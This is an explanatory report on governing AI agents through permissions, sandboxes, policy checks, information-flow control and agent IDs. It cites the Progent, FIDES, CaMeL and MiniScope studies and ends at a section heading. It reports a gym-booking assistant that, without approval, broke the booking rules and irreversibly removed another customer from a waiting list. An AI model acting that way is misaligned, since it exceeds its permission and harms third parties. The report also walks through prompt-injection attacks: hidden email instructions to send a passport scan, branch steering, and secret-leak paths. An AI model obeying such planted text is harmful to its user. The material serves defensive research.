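# Governing AI agents through interfaces, identity and permissions

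## Agents, permissions and identity: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions through software tools on someone's behalf, with limited supervision. Agents write and run code, search company files, answer email and buy things online. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them from other software in two ways. Agents deal directly with systems such as flight-booking sites, whereas a chatbot affects the world only through the person who reads its answers. They can also work from loose instructions, while a conventional program needs exact ones. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly describes agents as systems that decide and act with limited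 human supervision to reach complex goals.

Three other parties can set limits on what an agent does. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The operator is the company that runs the agent as a service. The site is the website or online service where the agent acts. Much of the dispute over governing agents is about whose limits should count.

### How a tool call reaches the world

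A language model produces only text, so other software has to turn that text into action. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the usual arrangement. The developer's application sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, with the format of each tool's inputs. If the task requires a tool, the model's output includes a tool call, which is a structured block containing the tool's name and arguments. The arguments for an email tool might be the recipient, the subject and the text. Ordinary software then extracts the arguments, runs the operation and sends the result back to the model as new input. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or something else stops it.

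The model requests tool calls but never executes them, so whoever runs the tool can control whether a request is carried out. Most tools run in the developer's own application, which can inspect every call before executing it. A few, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, and the developer usually sees those calls only after they have finished.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to outside software and data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions. The July 2026 MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a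 tool call, but it doesn't prescribe a particular screen or procedure for this.

Surapani and colleagues write that "the model proposes". The surrounding system must then establish who is behind the proposal, decide whether to allow the action, enforce the decision and keep a record. They want this to happen at every tool call. The alternative is to give a program a broad credential when it starts and trust it from then on, which is much riskier with an agent because nobody specified its next step in advance. But even when each call is checked, the checking software has only the tool's name, the arguments and perhaps some history, which may not be enough to tell whether an email to a stranger serves the principal's purpose or somebody else's.

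### Training, law and architecture

Developers can govern an AI agent by training its model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Legislators and courts can impose duties and penalties on the people and companies behind the agent. A third way to govern agents is to shape the systems through which they act: the permissions they hold, the credentials they present, the screens on which people approve their actions, and the websites that grant or deny them access.

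Chan and colleagues compare work on the model itself to driver training, and outside systems to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. Roads need both, and the paper treats the two as complements. Its catalogue of "agent infrastructure" covers systems that attribute actions to someone, shape an agent's dealings with others, or help repair harm. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, treat the user interface as a separate target for governance because users don't see training or infrastructure at work. As an example of law and design working together, they note that the US, the UK, the EU and Canada already require marketing emails to contain a one-click unsubscribe button.

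The idea that technical design governs conduct is older than today's agents. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) distinguishes four things that regulate behaviour. Law works through the threat of state punishment, social norms through the threat of community disapproval, and markets through price. The fourth is architecture, the physical and built world. For example, a highway and a railway line between two neighbourhoods make it harder for their residents to mix, regardless of the law. Online, the architecture is code, the software and hardware that determine whether a visitor needs a password, whether a transaction leaves traces, and whether people can encrypt their messages.

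In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, a magazine essay of January 2000, Lessig argued that governments could regulate the internet, contrary to a popular view, because its designers could change it and governments could push them to. He used identification as an example. A driver's licence reveals its holder's name, age and address to anyone who checks it. An online certificate could prove that its holder is an adult and reveal nothing else, but only if the people who write the code have a reason to build it that way. Lessig worried that the public would have no part in that choice. Designers of identifiers for AI agents now face the same choice about how much to reveal.

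Agents also change the balance among the four regulators. Shame and fines affect a program only indirectly, through the principal and the operator or through what the model has learned in training. Architecture constrains the agent directly. For example, a cleverly worded email cannot get an agent to make a payment if the agent has no tool or other route for making one.

### Authentication, authorization and least privilege

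Computer security has had terms for such controls for half a century. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting access to particular information. For agents, authorization also covers actions, so it means deciding whether the requester may do what it asks. At a border, for example, a passport is used to authenticate a traveller and a visa to authorize their stay.

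An agent's identity is easy to confuse with its permissions. A site may be able to identify the agent that sent a request but not tell whether that agent is allowed to take the requested action for a given person. Often the site cannot identify the agent either. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on security habits around agents, reports that people commonly share their own passwords with agents. The site then authenticates the user, and its records may not show whether the user or the agent acted.

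Saltzer and Schroeder also set out principles for designing secure systems. The most important here is least privilege, which means that a program should have only the access its present task needs. This doesn't prevent errors, but it limits the damage they can do. Two other principles help enforce it. A system should refuse access unless someone has expressly allowed it, so that an oversight tends to block legitimate use rather than expose the system to harm. The system should also check every access, not just the first.

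Applying least privilege requires knowing what a task needs. The developers of a payroll program know this in advance, but an agent told to "sort out my trip" might need the calendar, several booking sites and an airline's chat window, and which of these it needs may become clear only as it works. Booth and colleagues' open questions include how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment what actions it will need to take. Granting access to everything is easier, but NIST warns that an agent with broad access may try many routes to its goal and delete whole datasets or codebases in the process.

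Computer systems record permissions in two main ways. An access control list is attached to the object it protects. A file, for example, carries a list of the users who may open it, and the system checks each requester against the list. A capability is an unforgeable token that names one object and proves its holder's right to use it. Like a key, it works for whoever has it. Some delegation credentials for agents, which are signed records of who authorised an agent to do what, build on capabilities.

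### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive optional debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing information.

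Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the company and the user. The compiler had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given action. Nobody had broken in, and the compiler's code had been correct when it was written. A check for forbidden file names would have needed revision with every new sensitive file, and it could have blocked legitimate requests to write in that directory. The staff added a command for switching between the two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy concluded that the system should be based on capabilities. Under that design, the user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and the compiler uses that ticket to write the debugging output. A user without a ticket for the billing file cannot direct the output there.

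Writers on agents use Hardy's term "confused deputy" for two different situations. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a case close to Hardy's original. An employee with no access to the personnel database asks the company's agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access for administrative work, discloses the figures. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an attacker plants content that the agent will read, and that content steers how the agent uses its legitimate authority.

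Planted content of this kind is called prompt injection when the agent wrongly treats text in a web page, email or file as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve them for interview. It also explains why the problem is hard to fix. In SQL injection, an older flaw, text that an attacker typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers solved this by passing commands and data separately, so that the database can never execute the data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and documents as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train models to give priority to real instructions, or mark the untrusted passages, but these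 measures only make attacks harder and don't rule them out.

David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the flaw. The article advises assuming that an attacker may be able to use every tool the agent has, and restricting those tools with ordinary code. It especially recommends reducing a model's privileges to a party's level while the model processes text from that party. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no powers that the stranger lacks.

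Hardy's remedy only partly works for agents. Capabilities can keep an agent away from anything outside its task, but the agent still chooses which capabilities to use within the task, and planted text can influence that choice. Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, Surapani and colleagues list as a threat an agent that is allowed to both read private data and send messages, which is enough to leak the data.

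### A hotel booking and its five points of control

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a hotel for a conference, spending up to $600. The assistant can read the user's email and calendar. It takes the dates from the calendar and the venue from the organiser's message, compares rooms, and books one. Now suppose a stranger has sent the user an email with hidden instructions for any assistant to book a certain "partner hotel" at a non-refundable $590 and email the hotel a scan of the user's passport. Someone can impose a rule at five points between the user's request and the booking.

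| Point of control | Who sets the rule | What a rule there might do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval screen | The operator designs it and the user answers | Show the hotel, price and terms, and wait for a yes |
| Policy check | The operator, the user or an employer | Refuse any email that carries an identity document |
| Credential | The email or calendar provider, with the user's consent | Let the assistant read mail but not send it |
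| Hotel's site | The hotel | Refuse agents, or admit only those that identify themselves |
| Payment | The bank or card issuer, with the user | Decline any charge above $600 |

The stranger's email gets past several of these controls. A spending limit does not stop a bad booking at $590, and a hotel involved in the fraud will admit any agent. A read-only credential for the mailbox would stop the assistant from emailing the passport scan, but it would also stop it from telling an honest hotel about a late arrival. Narrower credentials are harder to get because, as Surapani and colleagues note, an ordinary permission to send email does not specify the recipient. A policy check can fill that gap if the policy's author thought to cover passports. The approval screen is the only control that shows the action to a person who knows the purpose of the trip, and it works only if that person reads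 the screen. NIST warns that frequent requests teach people to click "allow" by reflex.

An AI agent can cause harm without any attacker. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government security agency, highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to make a gym booking. Without the user's approval, the assistant changed the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. If the gym's system had checked whether one customer may alter another's place, it would have blocked the removal, regardless of why the assistant attempted it. In guidance published with foreign partners in May, ASD (2026) had already advised organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to combine strict limits on privileges with identity management,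 monitoring and human oversight.

Few people would rely on a single point of control, but they disagree about which matters most. One view, close to David C's, favours policy checks and credentials, because ordinary code cannot be talked out of a rule. Another puts identity first. Chan and colleagues argue that if every action can be traced to a responsible person or company, other parties have more reason to trust agents and existing law is easier to apply. Others would let each site decide which agents to admit and on what terms. Feng and colleagues emphasise the interface, where users can see what an agent is doing and interrupt it. One objection to all these approaches is that an agent with a verified identity and valid permissions can still do harm, so outside controls cannot replace better training and stronger law.

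## Confining agents with permissions enforced by software

Some models already resist most prompt injections on their own. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) planted malicious instructions in the data that agents read. With no outside defence, the attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injection. Such rates might be tolerable for accidental faults, but they are less reassuring against an attacker, who can reword an email until it works or send the same one to a million people. Filters that scan text for attacks have the same weakness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes filtering as an arms race in which attackers find a new way around each detector, and Shi and colleagues found three trained detectors ineffective on one of their two benchmarks.

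The alternative, which David C also recommends, is to assume that the model will be fooled and to put the limits in code that it cannot change. In most designs an agent affects the world only through tool calls, which ordinary software can check far more reliably than prose. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption explicit by defining a system as secure if every call that runs falls within the permissions the user granted, even when an adversary chooses both the language model and the data that the agent reads. In deterministic enforcement, ordinary code checks each request and always gives the same answer to the same request. Its main attraction is that this kind of security guarantee still holds when a new model or a new attack comes out.

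Engineers have built on this idea in four main ways, which differ in how much the checking code can consider. A sandbox restricts files and network connections, while a policy check looks at the tool and its arguments. Information-flow control also considers where the data came from. Privilege separation limits what the planning model may read.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running a program. The operator lists the folders that the agent may read or change and the servers it may contact. Whenever one of the agent's commands tries to open a file or a connection, the operating system checks the list and refuses anything that isn't on it. No command the agent writes can change the list. A coding agent confined to one project folder, with no network access, can ruin that project but can do little harm outside it.

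Confining an agent this way works well when the task has an obvious boundary. The hotel booking in the previous section doesn't have one, because the assistant may need to email a hotel about a late arrival, and the same connection could also be used to send out a passport scan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes more generally that once a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible-looking message.

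Permissions are also hard to enforce on agents that work through a web browser. Such an agent may act by clicking at a position on the screen, and a rule about clicks is useless unless the software checking it can tell what is under the pointer. Shi and colleagues leave graphical interfaces out of their system for now. *ceLLMate* (2025) describes a sandbox that instead checks HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website. A purchase or a change of address sends such a request whichever button triggers it, so one rule covers every route to the action, and existing agents need no changes. Whoever writes the rule still has to know which request on a given site spends money and which only loads a page.

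### Checking each call against a policy

Progent, a system built by Shi and colleagues, checks an agent's tool calls against a policy, which is a written set of rules about which calls may run. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on its arguments. For the hotel task, the rules might allow the assistant to read the calendar, search for rooms, book one if the price is at most $600, and send email only to the conference organiser. When the agent requests a call, Progent applies the "forbid" rules first and then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches no rule. An email to the "partner hotel" matches none, so Progent blocks it and returns an error message, and the agent can carry on with the booking.

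Nobody wants to write a new policy for every errand, so Progent has a language model write one from the user's request, before that model has seen any outside text. As results come in, the model proposes updates. This reopens the door to injection, because a poisoned email could persuade the model to propose a looser policy. Progent handles this with a comparison that involves no language model. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

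A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, settles the question by looking for a call that P′ allows and P blocks. If it finds one, the update is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, then, the agent's permissions can only shrink. In the authors' tests 6% of updates were expansions.

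Checks like this are not yet standard. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they let developers choose which tools an agent has but do not check the values in each call by default.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control labels every piece of data with its origin and who may see it. These labels make it possible to distinguish an email the user asked for from an identical one that a stranger's text prompted, which a rule about a tool call's arguments cannot do. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that works this way.

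Here, a label ℓ records whether data is trusted or untrusted and which people may read it. The expression ℓ ⊑ π means that ℓ is no more restrictive than the label π. When the agent derives something new from two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either source was untrusted, and only people who could read both sources may read it.

Now take a tool call with n arguments. The decision to make the call has a label ℓ₀, which reflects everything the model had read when it decided, and the arguments have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. The policy sets a ceiling π for each. The call may run only if

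ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every i from 0 to n.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that two policies of this form are enough for most practical cases. Under the trusted-action policy, the decision to act and any argument on which safety depends must come from a trusted context. Under the permitted-flow policy, a tool may send data d to recipients R only if R ⊆ readers(d), meaning every recipient already has the right to read it. Tools that send data out must satisfy at least one of the two policies.

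In the hotel example, the user is the only permitted reader of the passport scan, and the stranger's email is untrusted. Suppose the model reads that email, is fooled, and requests a call to send the scan to the partner hotel. The trusted-action policy blocks the call because the model decided on it after reading untrusted text. The permitted-flow policy also blocks it because the hotel is not a permitted reader. But if the user had typed "send my passport to the hotel", giving its address, and the model had read nothing untrusted, the same call would satisfy the trusted-action policy and go ahead.

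Strict tracking would soon stop the legitimate task too, because the organiser's message about the venue also comes from outside. Once the model has read it, every later decision is untrusted, including the booking. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents. It can also send a query about the contents to a separate, quarantined model that has no tools, and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. A yes-or-no answer leaves almost no room for an injected instruction, so a policy can accept it where it would refuse free text.

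### Separating the planner from the reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the quarantined model as a way for an assistant to resist prompt injection. Two years later, Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a system built around this idea. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, described the design as a welcome advance after two and a half years of very little progress.

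In CaMeL a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads untrusted text and returns values, but it cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. For the hotel booking, the program might look like this:

```
dates  = calendar.find("conference")
mail   = email.find(sender="organiser")
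venue  = ask_reader("Where is the venue?", mail)
rooms  = hotels.search(venue, dates, max_price=600)
choice = ask_reader("Which room is nearest?", rooms)
hotels.book(choice)
```

The privileged model finishes this plan before anyone opens an email. No line in it sends a message, so nothing a stranger writes can cause the assistant to send one. Untrusted text can still change the values the plan uses. For example, a dishonest hotel could word its listing so that the reading model picks it. To guard against this, the interpreter records the source of every value, so at the last line it can detect that `choice` depends on outside text. According to TechSpot, the interpreter can then block the action or ask the user to confirm it.

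*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that one plan of this type, with tagged data, keeps the user's private notes from the attacker whatever the quarantined model does. The proof depends on what the attacker can observe. If the attacker can see refused requests and their arguments, the refusals can reveal something about the notes, but showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

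### Computing the smallest set of permissions

All four mechanisms need someone to decide what the task requires, and agents are poor judges of this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test over 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Zhu and colleagues' MiniScope instead calculates what the task requires.

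MiniScope builds on OAuth, the standard that lets one service act on a user's account at another without learning the password. An OAuth permission is called a scope, and each scope covers a published list of operations. MiniScope arranges scopes in a hierarchy, placing one above another if it covers all the same operations and more. Many operations fall under several scopes, including 24 of the 37 in Google Calendar, so choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately may not give the best result.

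The agent first submits its plan as a list of calls. For each scope v, let x(v) be 1 if MiniScope requests that scope and 0 if it does not. MiniScope then solves an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables take only whole-number values:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v) over all scopes v,

subject to Σ x(v) ≥ 1 over the scopes that permit call i, for every call i in the plan.

MiniScope chooses scopes so that at least one permits each call and the total number of operations they cover is as small as possible. Suppose the hotel assistant has to read the calendar's settings and its events. One narrow scope permits the first call and covers 2 operations, another permits the second and covers 5, and a broad read-only scope permits both and covers 12. MiniScope requests the two narrow scopes because their counts add up to 7, which is less than 12. It then shows the request to the user,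 who can allow it once, for the session or always, or refuse it. The agent gets a session token and never holds the user's real credentials. MiniScope checks each call before attaching the credentials and passing the call on.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on synthetic requests to ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. When they had language models choose the minimal permissions instead, proprietary models found the optimal set 70–83% of the time and open ones only 20–34%. Using the solver, they also found six existing connectors that requested more access than they needed. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18–60% of requests led to a permission prompt, depending on the type of user.

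The smallest set of permissions is not always as clear-cut as the formula suggests. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. It found several minimal sets, none of which contained another, for 3.2% of Google tasks and about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services. A cost function can still pick one, but counting operations treats reading a calendar colour and deleting a mailbox as equally serious unless somebody assigns different weights. MiniScope allows other cost functions, and the paper leaves the choice to further research.

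### What the tests found

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It contains 97 ordinary user tasks, and its attacks are instructions planted in the data the agent reads.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent with no checks let 152 attacks through, and FIDES with its policies on let none through. With the policies off, FIDES let 21 through, so hiding text in variables is not enough on its own. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, which partly guaranteed the security result. The test shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but a company labelling its own data has no list of future attacks to work from.

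When there was no attack, FIDES with policies completed considerably fewer tasks than the unprotected agent: 59% rather than 75% of office tasks, 41% rather than 70% of travel tasks, 53% rather than 99% of banking tasks and 48% rather than 93% of Slack tasks. Under the same policies, an ordinary agent, which reads everything directly, completed only 38% of banking tasks and 20% of Slack tasks, so the variables in FIDES recover some of the tasks lost to the policies.

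In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The share of tasks completed changed little on either. GPT-4o ran both the agent and the policy writer. These figures assume a careless user who approves every expansion. With a careful reviewer, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. Attacks aimed at Progent itself, such as text telling the policy writer to permit the attacker's tools, raised the success rate only slightly. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports an independent rerun of Progent on AgentDojo in which no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks while under attack.

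*Twin Agent* (2026) retested CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Garby and colleagues reran the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. They measured the effect of turning CaMeL's policy checks on and off, rather than comparing CaMeL with an ordinary agent, and some of their attack runs did not finish.

| Tested by | Defence and benchmark | Model | Tasks completed, without → with | Successful attacks, without → with |
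|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | FIDES, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 70–99% → 41–59%, by environment | 152 → 0 |
| Shi and colleagues | Progent, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | Little change | 39.9% → 1.0% |
| Shi and colleagues | Progent, ASB | GPT-4o | Little change | 70.3% → 3.9% |
| *Twin Agent* | CaMeL, AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% → 30.9% | 41.5% → 0% |
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL's policy checks, AgentDojo banking | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% → 37.5% | 1 of 240 → 0 of 231 |
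| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL's policy checks, AgentDojo banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% → 37.5% | 4 of 382 → 0 of 357 |

*Twin Agent* gave CaMeL 3 attempts at each plan instead of the original 10, which accounts for some of the loss. CaMeL's developers had reported about 35% for the same model. The last two rows are more informative because they separate the effect of the architecture from that of the policy checks. With the checks off, CaMeL still stopped all but 5 of 622 attacks. Garby and colleagues explain that in about two-thirds of the banking cases, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Turning the checks on stopped the remaining 5 attacks but roughly halved the number of tasks completed. The checks seem to add too little protection on a benchmark like this to justify that drop, but they may be justified for a bank facing attackers who have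 studied the system.

In a test from October 2026, *INFUSE* adapted the ideas behind CaMeL and Progent to agents that type commands into a shell, and ran them with five models on 200 combinations of attack and task. Neither adaptation measurably improved security, but a defence built into the model did. *INFUSE* limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, which leave out much of the original systems. However, a developer who adds a check to an existing coding agent may well build something closer to the adaptations than to the originals. A shell is also a hard case for any policy, because a single command can do almost anything.

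Garby and colleagues found two leaks in how CaMeL tracks secret data. In the first, a program sets a variable `rich` to true, then changes it to false if the bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change happens, so when the balance is high, `rich` stays public and the agent may email its value to anyone. The second leak occurs when a blocked attempt fails in a way that depends on a secret. If ordinary code outside the interpreter keeps retrying, an attacker can extract the secret one bit at a time. FIDES has a related gap because it tracks the copying of data but not what an observer might infer from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues deliberately left this gap open because they judged that closing it would block too many legitimate actions.

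Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, runs inside an interpreter whose protections they proved correct by computer. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, it stopped all but 2 of 1,296 attacks when enforcement was always on. This suggests that CaMeL's score halved because of its particular design and policies. However, Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies, and it can declare in advance that it will trust certain data.

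### The loss of usefulness

An assistant that finishes half as many jobs is hard to sell, and people may switch the protection off. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also built FIDES, reply that the usual comparison is unfair. Real products ask the user before an unprotected agent takes each consequential step. Published scores for unprotected agents assume unlimited approvals, while those for protected agents count only tasks finished without human help.

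Their alternative measure, TCR@k, counts the tasks an agent completes with at most k human interventions. An intervention occurs when the policies cannot clear a tool call and a person has to decide. Information-flow control reduces interventions because the software can approve safe actions without asking. In their AgentDojo tests, even a basic version cut interventions by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks.

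PRUDENTIA is a version of FIDES in which the planning model is told the policies and takes them into account when it plans. It can ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email contains ten errands, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. Without human help, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES. It also needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions. These were counted as if the user would approve every questionable call in a run that ends well, so the count measures interruptions and not the quality of the user's decisions. Each answer also matters more with endorsement, because a user who overlooks one planted instruction among the ten errands has vouched for it.

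Better models help to some extent. In the travel environment, FIDES scored 41% with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a model that reasons at length before answering and made better use of the variables. But CaMeL with policies scored 37.5% with both models that Garby and colleagues tried, which suggests that a strict policy limits the score however good the planner is. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about teams of agents. Changing which agents share information recovers some usefulness, but recovering more would require a safe way to relax the labels. Researchers also lack an agreed way to measure the trade-off between security and usefulness. Surapani and colleagues want tests to report wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users alongside the share of attacks prevented.

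### The labour of writing policies

Ordinary code enforces whatever rules it has, including bad ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) also raise a common complaint about the exactness such systems require.

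The systems address the problem in different ways. MiniScope takes its permissions from documentation that services have already published. FIDES used three generic policies for all of AgentDojo, although someone had to label the data first. Progent has a language model write the policies. On AgentDojo, the model's first policy, without later updates, reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%.

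Having a model write the policy brings back some of the uncertainty that the approach was meant to remove. Progent's checks are deterministic, but the policy is a model's guess about what the task needs. On ASB, most of its failures occurred because the model's policy allowed malicious tools with names and descriptions close to those of legitimate ones. Rules written by people with more knowledge of the tools reduced attack success there to zero. Organisations will probably write a few firm rules by hand, such as a ban on emailing identity documents, and leave the details of each task to a model. Progent supports this by applying the fixed rules first, so that no generated policy can override a prohibition.

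### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL plans before it reads any data, which works for "book a room near the venue" but not for "deal with whatever the organiser asks for", because the second plan depends on what the email says. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls would solve it whatever the data contained. By their count, only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks fail this test, compared with about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. Usefulness therefore depends heavily on the kind of work, and an average over the whole benchmark hides this.

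One option is to let a little information through, as FIDES does with its yes-or-no answers. Another is to write the alternatives into the plan beforehand. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied this second approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where nearly every step depends on what appears. The planner writes one program with branches for the situations it expects. Large closed models kept up to 57% of their performance with this method. The paper also describes an attack called branch steering, in which a malicious page leads the reading model to report something false, so the program takes a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation.

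When a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a document, the software's labels don't show whether those instructions can be trusted. The two attacks that succeeded against Randori both involved a request to read a file and make the payment it specified. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers had encountered the same problem and excluded it from the threats they meant to stop. The software can either refuse all such payments or ask a person about each one.

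### Misuse within granted permissions

Permissions do not stop attacks that use only the actions they allow, as the systems' developers acknowledge. MiniScope offers no protection against an attack that stays within a scope the user has granted, for example by changing the recipient of an email the agent may send. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that operate within the least privilege for the task. They also removed two travel attacks from AgentDojo that steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the source of the information could simply falsify it, which would deceive a human as well.

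They reply that permissions are one layer of defence and work best around a model that is hard to fool. Adding Progent to Claude Sonnet 4 reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. This is a reasonable answer to injected commands, since an attack succeeds only if both the model and the policy fail. It is weaker against persuasion, where the harmful action and the intended one are the same call. In the hotel example, every mechanism described here can keep the passport scan from leaving the mailbox, given a suitable rule. The non-refundable booking is harder to stop, because the software needs a rule about acceptable hotels or has to ask the user.

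## Proving who an agent is and whom it acts for

The checks described so far all run on the side of the user and the operator, where the hotel cannot see them. The hotel has to decide whether to accept a room request, but it may not know whether a person or a program sent it, or whether the person who will pay has agreed to it. If the booking turns out to be fraudulent, the hotel and the bank will also want to know who was responsible.

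An agent ID could identify an agent and carry information about it, while a delegation credential could show what the user has authorised it to do. A hotel dealing with an agent needs both, because the agent's identity doesn't establish its permissions.

### What an agent ID contains

An investigator can use an aircraft's tail number to look up its maintenance record and past incidents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar identifiers for AI systems. Without them, people harmed by an AI system may not know whom to investigate or whom to ask to shut it down. Existing identifiers are inadequate because a user account is too coarse to tell the user's agents apart, an access key works at only one service, and a program can easily fake its name.

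An agent ID consists of a unique identifier and a set of attributes, which can be any information that might help someone decide how to deal with the agent.

The identifier refers to an instance, which is one running copy of the software with its own user and history. In a chatbot, an instance is roughly one chat session. Two copies of the same assistant can behave very differently if one has just read a malicious email. To stop one misbehaving copy, a hotel that could identify only the software would have to block every customer who used it.

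The paper's suggested ID format joins the two levels, so the assistant in the hotel example might have the ID `travel-assistant-4:7f3c`. The part before the colon is the same for every copy of the system and changes when the operator replaces or retrains the underlying model. The part after the colon identifies one instance. The paper tentatively suggests keeping the same ID when a user closes a session and reloads it later, because the earlier history still affects how the agent behaves.

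Attributes can describe the agent's past behaviour, its properties, its current instructions and memory, or its relationships with other agents. For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest including only the system card (a document describing the system and its test results), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

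Links between instances let the police trace sub-agents back to the user responsible for them. Suppose a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent creates sub-agents, perhaps with several different operators, to make the calls. The telephone company records each calling agent's ID, and when victims complain, the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The paper concedes that the police could often trace the callers through their internet addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time. The scammer could also avoid IDs by running the agents privately or choosing operators that don't issue them, unless the telephone company required an ID before connecting a call.

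An ID is also useless if the hotel can't verify it. Ordinary encrypted web connections already prevent an attacker from altering the ID on its way to the hotel, and operators can make their IDs harder to forge by signing them digitally. An attacker could still copy a genuine ID and attach it to a different agent. Preventing that requires a cryptographic link between the ID and the messages that the identified agent instance sends.

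Even a verified ID may contain false information. In April 2024, GPT-4's system card still described the original version, although OpenAI had released several newer ones. The hotel also has to trust whoever issued the ID, a problem the paper sets aside.

Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with agent IDs, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. They would still allow agents without IDs, perhaps with stricter limits on how many requests those agents can make. An ID does not have to reveal the user's name, but it can make the user easier to trace. A later section discusses this privacy risk.

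### The infrastructure around the ID

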